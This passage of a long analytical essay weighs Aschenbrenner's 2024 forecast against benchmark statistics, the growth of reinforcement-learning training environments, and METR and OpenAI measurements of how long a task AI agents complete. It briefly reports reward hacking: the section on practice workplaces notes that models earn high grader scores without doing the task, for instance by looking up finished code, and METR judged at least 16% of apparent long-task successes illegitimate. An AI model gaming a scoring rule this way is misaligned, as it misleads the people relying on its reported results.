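The gain therefore grows with the model's existing ability, at least until scores approach 100%. We should expect this if written steps release ability, but many added tools would produce the same pattern. A calculator, for example, may help a model a great deal, but only if the model can set up the equation. A predictable gain is evidence that an aid works together with existing ability, but it doesn't show how much the aid itself contributes.

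The same approach worked for agents, though the evidence is weaker. Ruan and colleagues used fewer than 30 models with post-training to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They held out the top tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores closely even though the remaining models scored more than 10 points lower. But this tested the formula on very few models, and when they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, it somewhat underestimated the stronger ones. Coding ability had the largest weight in the formula for both benchmarks.

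They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released by September. The forecasts were reasonable overall but somewhat off for direct answers on GSM8K. The estimated benefit of chain of thought is the difference between two forecasts, so an error in the direct-answer forecast affects that estimate too.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried the method on 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of reasoning question. He used the lower 80% of scores on each kind to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was less than half of what he got from model size alone, but the error was nearly 100 times larger for questions about the timing of events than for logical deduction. One set of components can therefore predict performance very well on some new tasks and badly on others.

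### Epoch's index and a second factor

Epoch AI now combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α:

> score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. Because the formula separates a model's capability from a benchmark's difficulty and slope, it can be used to compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

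Ho and colleagues estimated a capability score for each of 179 models from 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the capability score accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. However, fitting known results is easier than forecasting new ones. METR's time horizon provides a better test. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take people. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

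The formula's errors varied with the developers' priorities. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same division using principal components. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights on simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Agent tasks carry much of this component's weight, so two models with the same general score may differ in the kind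 of work Aschenbrenner's forecast is about. Epoch AI has since added separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

The first component's share of the variance depends on which models and tests a researcher includes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported almost 70% and found that up to three components exceeded what chance would produce. A general factor appears every time, but its exact share means little outside one collection of scores.

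### Predicting agents from cheap questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder agent tasks. It used scores for 14 models on four agent benchmarks and 19 ordinary ones, which together contain nearly 60,000 questions. For each agent benchmark, the researchers picked the 100 questions that best predicted models' scores on it. They chose the questions and fitted a prediction formula using 13 models, then predicted the remaining model's score, and repeated this for every model.

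| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order of the models was correct. On average, the error was 3.8 points and the correlation was 0.81, at less than a hundredth of the cost of running the agents. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but the lowest correlation, probably because the models' scores were so close together that small errors changed their order.

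The selected questions are a reason not to read too much into the predictions. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing code from text descriptions, yet of the 100 questions selected to predict performance on it, 65 test the understanding of images and only 7 test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so only the visual puzzles still distinguished between them. Skill at visual puzzles can hardly be what lets a model repair software, but the puzzles can predict coding performance because the same models are good at both, whatever the reason.

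It is also easier to predict a model's score with an aid than to predict how much the aid raises that score. All the agent scores came from one scaffold, OpenHands, so they don't show how much each model would gain from a better one. The gap between two models can change greatly between scaffolds. Gains also vary with the task. The extra reasoning that Aggarwal and colleagues tested helped Gemini 3.8 Flash on long computer tasks but not on short ones, and no single general score for the model could have predicted both results.

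Song and colleagues expect larger prediction errors for models with a new design or training method. Unhobbling often involves such changes, so the predictions are least reliable for the models most relevant to the argument.

### One ability or many rising together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Aschenbrenner's claim that past gains revealed general abilities fits the deep world much better.

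Some of the correlation arises simply because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 within categories, but warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. A 2025 model will score higher than GPT-2 on any test. Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between kinds of question fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

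Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When he let size influence the factors and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation split into two that accounted for 41% and 36%. However, the S-shape alone produced almost the same split, so adjusting for size can't have caused it. Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but his figure for that period comes from only four models.

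A substantial common factor remains after adjusting for model size and release date. It would also remain if skills improved together only because developers worked on each of them, since a developer with more money and better engineers can do more work on every skill than a rival releasing a model of the same size in the same month.

Model families provide better evidence for the deep world. Within each family, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer uses much the same recipe for every size in a family, so extra compute raised many scores together without separate work on each skill. But the scores could have this common cause without reflecting a shared ability. Extra compute could improve each skill separately, just as a larger budget lets a library buy more books on both chemistry and law.

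### Training models narrowly on purpose

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual skill and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by training several copies of one base model on a single skill each, using the same amount of computing, and another copy on ordinary text for comparison. In the deep world, practice at one demanding skill should raise scores on others. The researchers could then give every copy the same aid, such as a code sandbox, and test whether the gain depends on a copy's general ability or on the skill it practiced. Ruan, Song and Epoch AI all analyzed existing models, so none of them ran this experiment.

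The data Ruan and colleagues collected include a rough version of its first half. Meta made Code Llama by training its Llama 2 models on at least 500 billion more tokens, mostly code.

| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters, before → after | 70 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8% → 33.5% | 29.9% → 54.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8% → 31.1% | 69.8% → 59.7% |
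| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.7% → 60.8% | 87.3% → 78.2% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.0% → 64.0% | 83.7% → 75.2% |

Coding improved by more than 20 points while everything else in the table got worse. So scores that rise together across ordinary models can move in opposite directions when a developer trains for only one of them, which counts against a single ability behind them all. But the extra training may also have made the models forget some of what they knew, which could hide a smaller general benefit. Mixing ordinary text into the training would reduce the forgetting, and a comparison copy would help measure it. Narrow training also sometimes carries over. The practice tasks that Wang and colleagues built for computer use brought smaller gains on websites outside the training set as well.

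The closest evidence for the second half of the experiment comes from the DeepSeek-Coder family, which its developer trained mainly on code. According to Ruan and colleagues, these models began to benefit from chain of thought on math problems with less training compute than ordinary families needed, but the benefit then grew more slowly as compute increased. Training on code therefore affected how much chain of thought helped, even on math problems.

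## What developers' training practice shows

Outsiders can't rerun a large developer's training with one part left out, but they can look at what developers build and buy for it. In 2025 and 2026, developers spent heavily on simulated workplaces where models practise specific tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer database. Some critics see this spending as evidence that models can't pick up new work the way people do. If they are right, many of the recent gains came from teaching separate skills, and Aschenbrenner was wrong to treat such gains as signs of general ability.

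### Practice workplaces

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting together with the actions a model can take in it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a 2026 Epoch AI review, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program. One task might be to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. A grader, usually automatic, compares the result with a correct table and produces a score, which reinforcement learning uses as the reward. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, such as fixing a particular bug.

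The training compares a model's attempts at a task with one another, so tasks the model always passes or always fails are useless. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks whenever a model improves, and would have to keep buying them even if earlier practice had carried over perfectly.

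Developers put much of their work into graders. Models find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the finished code in a later version of the project, and stopping them takes many rounds of revision.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
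| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that five training runs use the task, each making 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that cheap tasks end up costing them more.

Nobody has published an industry-wide count of training environments. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for one model, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. The six largest Chinese developers reportedly spend some $500 million a year with American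 data companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this covers all kinds of data work and that there is no separate figure for environments.

The first training environments covered math and coding, and office work is now one of the main areas of growth. Models have also begun to build environments themselves. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model built environments for practising tool use in about three minutes of processor time each, and 92.9% of its attempts succeeded. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a small model that practised on checked synthetic websites did better on other web benchmarks than models that practised on unchecked ones.

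### From 1% of the budget to more than the rest

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

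This first step fits the unhobbling argument very well, because $2 million of a new kind of training had the same effect as $180 million of the old kind. But developers then kept increasing post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch AI didn't expect the pace to last much more than a year.

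DeepSeek's published figures show that post-training quickly became a larger share of its training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 processor hours for post-training out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%. A year later, the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article by Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more computing to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

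Some of the largest gains came without a new base model. Industry analysts Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) credit OpenAI's progress over about 18 months to post-training on a single base model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5, and attributes the newer version's improvement to more training, harder environments and new learning methods. So these base models could support much better performance than their first post-trained versions showed. They may already have had the skills or only the capacity to learn them, a question the pass@k experiments only partly settled.

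Reinforcement learning also gets credit for gains made in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researcher Beren Millidge argued that people underrate this stage in a September 2026 discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (reported in Chinese by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*). Developers use mid-training to feed the model large amounts of synthetic reasoning, and he estimated that this gets it 80% of the way to its finished form. This bears on the view that reinforcement learning releases ability the model already has, because written reasoning can contain a whole method, while a pass-or-fail signal can't.

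### The inference from targeted training

Patel asked Aschenbrenner in 2024 where the data for office work would come from. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that developers' answer was to pay a chain of companies to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models won't soon learn that way, he argued, human-level AI isn't close.

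The inference is persuasive because developers know their models better than anyone else and are spending their own money. They can run experiments that outsiders can't, such as leaving spreadsheets out of training and testing how well the model then handles them. A developer that found training on one program was enough for all the others would be unlikely to pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack to train on.

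Patel also described what he thought models lacked. A biologist had told him that part of her job was judging whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel agreed but thought this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's other tasks have their own quirks. In his view, employers value people because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

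As a logical argument, though, the dilemma leaves out other explanations. Developers may expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell a spreadsheet assistant this year. They may also be unsure whether models will learn on the job, and pay to prepare for both outcomes. Their purchases are good evidence that current models do certain work worse, or less reliably, without practice, but weak evidence about what those models will do with the practice they have had.

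Patel's later essays changed the conclusion more than the premise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he called it an open empirical question whether training on enough environments would produce a general worker. His more specific reason for doubt was that models need so many attempts that a field has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies can try the same thing from the same starting point. Developers can arrange this for a checkout page by copying the website, but not for winning a court case or building a company, where one attempt takes years and nobody can replay it.

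By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). A year earlier he had found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give machines that ability. He now thinks such a system could do it, because computers can check many results in AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still describes GPT-6 as narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he has dropped the second half of his dilemma, because he no longer thinks narrowness will delay general AI by much.

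### Two different doubts

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the environments themselves. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. On this view, a model with fixed weights would fall behind even if practice in one simulated office carried over perfectly to another. Cheaper or more varied environments wouldn't answer this objection, but a model could still make the corrections in its context window, which current models can do to some extent.

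In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In pretraining, a model has something to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a task may produce only a single pass or fail. Epoch AI replied that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since the first reasoning models. It added that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking would.

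Ord's figure counts against teaching a model everything by trial and error, but it supports the release reading. If DeepSeek had run each of its 85,000 prompts 64 times, with one bit of feedback per attempt, the total would be 5.4 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, roughly the text of a novel. That much instruction could teach a good deal about office software, so the figure doesn't rule out teaching. But most of what the model uses on those tasks, including its knowledge of language, code and business, must have come from earlier training.

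### People train too, and copies share

The most common reply to Patel is that people also train for their jobs. Surgeons and pilots train for years, partly in simulators, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This is a fair objection to the claim that a general learner would never need targeted practice, but it doesn't address how much training models need. A new employee learns an unfamiliar expense system in an afternoon, while Patel estimates that models in training learn about a million times less from each example than people do. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he suggests that recent progress has come mostly from wider and better training data and much less from models learning faster.

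A better reply is that the cost of training a model is spread over many users. Training a person benefits one person, while every copy of a model shares what the model learned. At the high prices in the table, a developer would pay $300,000 for a copy of an office program, $2,000 for each of 300 tasks, and $2,400 per task for computing, or $1.62 million in total. If a million people use the result, that is $1.62 each, which would be worth paying even if the model could have worked out the program alone in an hour. Building in common skills therefore makes sense whether or not the model is a good learner.

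Patel anticipated this and accepted it for browsers and other common tools, but he argued that most jobs depend heavily on things particular to one company. The same arithmetic supports him, because spending the $1.62 million on training in the procedures of a firm with 100 employees would come to $16,200 per employee, and the firm would have to pay again when the procedures changed. A model has to learn such things from the material it finds at work.

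A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site took a position closer to Aschenbrenner's. The reader argued that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, took serious engineering, that without it people would have judged the same models nearly useless for programming, and that other jobs may need similar work. That is possible, but it would mean that the work is substantial and that someone has to do it again for each kind of job.

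### Whether practice in one field helps in another

People who expect this training to produce a general worker think that enough varied practice teaches skills that are useful everywhere, such as recovering from an error or carrying on when instructions are vague. Experiments can test this claim.

Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in math carry over to other fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than 20 existing open models and found that most of those that had become good at math had not improved much elsewhere. They also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on math alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating written solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other fields, while the copies trained by imitation often lost general abilities. So the same subject matter can produce broad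 or narrow gains depending on the training method. One likely reason, which the engineer Charlie O'Neill gave in the discussion with Millidge, is that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, which preserves general abilities but also limits how much new knowledge it can add.

If so, the transfer from math looks more like releasing an ability than teaching one. A model that has learned to check its steps in math can also check them in a physics problem, if it already knows the physics. Environment builders are less enthusiastic about math. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but carry over to other abilities less well than other tasks do.

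In a comparison closer to office work, DeepSeek took a model that had been through supervised training only and gave it reinforcement learning on just the synthetic agent tasks. Scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, so varied practice with tools carried over to tools the model hadn't practised with. Reinforcement learning limited to code and search brought no improvement on the same benchmarks. DeepSeek's full procedure is also consistent with limited transfer between fields. It trained separate specialists in six fields, including math, programming and search, which would have been unnecessary if training in one field had taught the rest. It then used their output to train a single model that did almost as well as each specialist.

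The most detailed evidence on variety comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied one ingredient of the training at a time, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how quickly failures declined. A "world" in their terms is a separate app, website or software project. Their fitted formula has the form

> L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

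where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one ingredient and L∞ is the part that more of this ingredient can't remove. A larger α means faster improvement. The last column below shows what doubling each ingredient would do for a model that succeeds half the time, on the generous assumption that L∞ is zero.

| What the developer doubles | α | Success rate, up from 50% |
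|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 0.44 | 60% |
| Variants of the tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | 57% |
| Number of different tasks | 0.26 | 56% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 53% |

He and colleagues defend the order of these effects but not the exact values. In all 21 combinations of model, field and training method they tried, adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding attempts. When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

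The tests for software repair and everyday apps used projects and apps that were absent from training. A model that had only memorized particular apps would gain nothing on these tests from practising on more apps, so the result is good evidence that varied practice builds a skill that extends to new software. But the new software called for the same line of work, so the result doesn't show that practice with apps would help a model run a negotiation. The improvement is also slow by human standards, since halving the removable part of L takes about five times as many worlds.

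In the computer-use results, part of the gain from practice on desktop programs and imitation websites also carried over to unfamiliar sites. Cursor, by contrast, trained Composer 2.5 in a simulation of its own scaffold and tools, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That is a sensible way to make a product, but it gives no reason to expect the model to be equally skilled in another company's software.

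### Small fixes and narrow skills

Aschenbrenner's argument required that fairly modest work could remove the remaining limits. The training of 2025 and 2026 is evidence against that for office work. Post-training grew from a negligible part of the budget to a major expense, and developers had to supply thousands of environments, tens of thousands of tasks and a great deal of written reasoning. A defender can point out that the total is still small beside the cost of computing, or that the first tenfold saving cost very little. But if developers only had to remove a restriction, they wouldn't need training environments such as a copy of Slack.

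The amount of training a skill requires doesn't show whether the skill is narrow. A language student may need two years of evening classes and still end up able to talk to anyone. The controlled studies suggest something similar on a smaller scale, with skill that carries over to new programs of a familiar kind but transfers less as the work becomes less similar.

Developers' own records could settle much of the question of whether practice builds general skill, but no developer has published how many environments a model needs to master each new program. If practice does build general skill, each new program should take fewer environments than the last, because the model can use what it has already learned. If the skills are separate, the thousandth program should take about as many as the tenth.

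## Real work compared with the 2024 forecast

An employer can judge a model's work without knowing how the model learned to do it. Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027, so as of December 2026 the forecast has about 13 months left. He also set a high standard by defining artificial general intelligence, in Situational Awareness, as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs.

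Some parts of the forecast have held up much better than others. By late 2026 the best models could often finish a clearly specified software task that would take a person a week. They did much worse on the tasks employees gave them during ordinary work, and people still decided what the work should be.

### Long tasks done alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it. They pay skilled people to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. Then they run a model six times on every task and fit a curve to its results. In simplified form, the curve is:

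> chance of success = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the statistical predictions above. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

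The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. It also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

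| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

Models soon became too capable for the test to measure precisely. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated METR chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on a set of tasks that included much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a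 Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the chart's main result is a horizon of about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The work week reported in November falls between her two forecasts.

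The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if those human times are off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

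A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a colleague. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the time horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. When METR reviewed the tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had met the scoring rule without properly doing the task.

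METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks. The options range from a simple loop to products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore measures each model's horizon in a scaffold that suits it, and the chart can't show how much of the growth came from better scaffolds. Liu and Han found small differences between mature scaffolds, which suggests that most of the growth came from the models.

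Aschenbrenner wanted an agent that could work for weeks, but such an agent may not need a time horizon of weeks. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split one hour of debugging among several people, while a project that takes months already consists of smaller pieces. Copies of an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore carry out a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months.

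### Onboarding to a workplace

METR writes its tasks so that someone new to the project can do them. It therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and notes that people who know a project well are often faster. This makes the comparison with people fair, but it leaves out the onboarding problem, because a model taking the test never has to learn how a particular company works.

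OpenAI's records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents cover work that does depend on such knowledge. An AI classifier uses the records to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the shares of tasks that agents completed without human help.

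| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula makes these figures roughly comparable with its chart. Fitting the formula to the two October results gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. On OpenAI's own work, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. But the October horizon was still only about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they moved on to harder tasks, these figures understate how fast the agents improved.

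*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap by requiring 80% success. Naam estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's chart for comparable models are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Fitting METR's formula to the OpenAI figures above also gives about 16 minutes for October, up from 13 in March, which is hardly any progress by this standard.

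However, the 16-minute figure is an extrapolation from tasks that take hours. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The METR-based figures in his comparison are uncertain too, because he inferred them from the models' scores on Epoch's general index. The gap at 50% is smaller but better supported.

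A lack of background knowledge may explain part of that gap, but the tasks differ in other ways. METR's tasks have exact instructions and a program that checks the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores dropped substantially when the scoring covered the whole result instead of only what a program could check. An employee's request may also leave out what the employee wants, which a person would ask about.

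There is some evidence that agents can learn a workplace. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff report that agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems. Researchers now post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for such questions had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A new employee would ask many of the same questions, and the answers depend on systems that exist only at OpenAI.

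The agents' success also varied widely between tasks within the company. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those writing code to run finished models. Both kinds of work require knowledge of OpenAI's systems, so missing background probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The coding tasks may also have been longer.

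For a more direct comparison with employees, Epoch AI had six models attempt tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on its general index. Those two lead on a broad range of benchmarks, so this is good evidence that a high general score doesn't yet mean a model can work to an employee's standard.

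### Doing the work of a researcher

Aschenbrenner cared most about AI research, because models that could do it would speed up everything else. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, three months after the end of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

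An intern of this kind does only part of a researcher's job. OpenAI describes research as a series of steps in which people design an improvement, write evaluations, build the software to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and add what works to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI therefore expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress.

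Judgment may be one of those tasks, since it lagged behind execution in METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its staff score the designs. Faisal reports that staff found none of them good enough to use. But Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, so they are weak evidence of how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

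Success is easier to judge in mathematics than in research on training methods, because problems are stated precisely and anyone with enough training can check a proof line by line. Someone inventing a training method has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and then interpret noisy results. A model might therefore be very good at mathematics and still be a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

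AI may speed up research greatly before it can replace a researcher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

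A small randomized experiment supports the idea that better models make researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The experiment covers only one task with a clear measure of success, so it doesn't show how much either model helps researchers choose what to study.

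### How much people delegate

At the start of 2026, a typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, so this much use might cost another company more than an employee.

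Researchers still supervise much of this work. Over six months in 2026, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agent may not have needed help each time, since someone watching may correct a detail that the agent would have fixed later, so the share of tasks completed without help may understate what the agents could do alone.

Researchers also rarely let agents choose the direction of the research. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. That share understates the importance of planning, since a plan takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Cotra's proposal for very long projects would require agents to take over much of that planning.

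In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These researchers evidently value the agents highly, but the answer doesn't mean that agents could do 40% of the jobs. A team might be willing to lose some members because the agents make the rest more productive.

### Access, trust and workplace change

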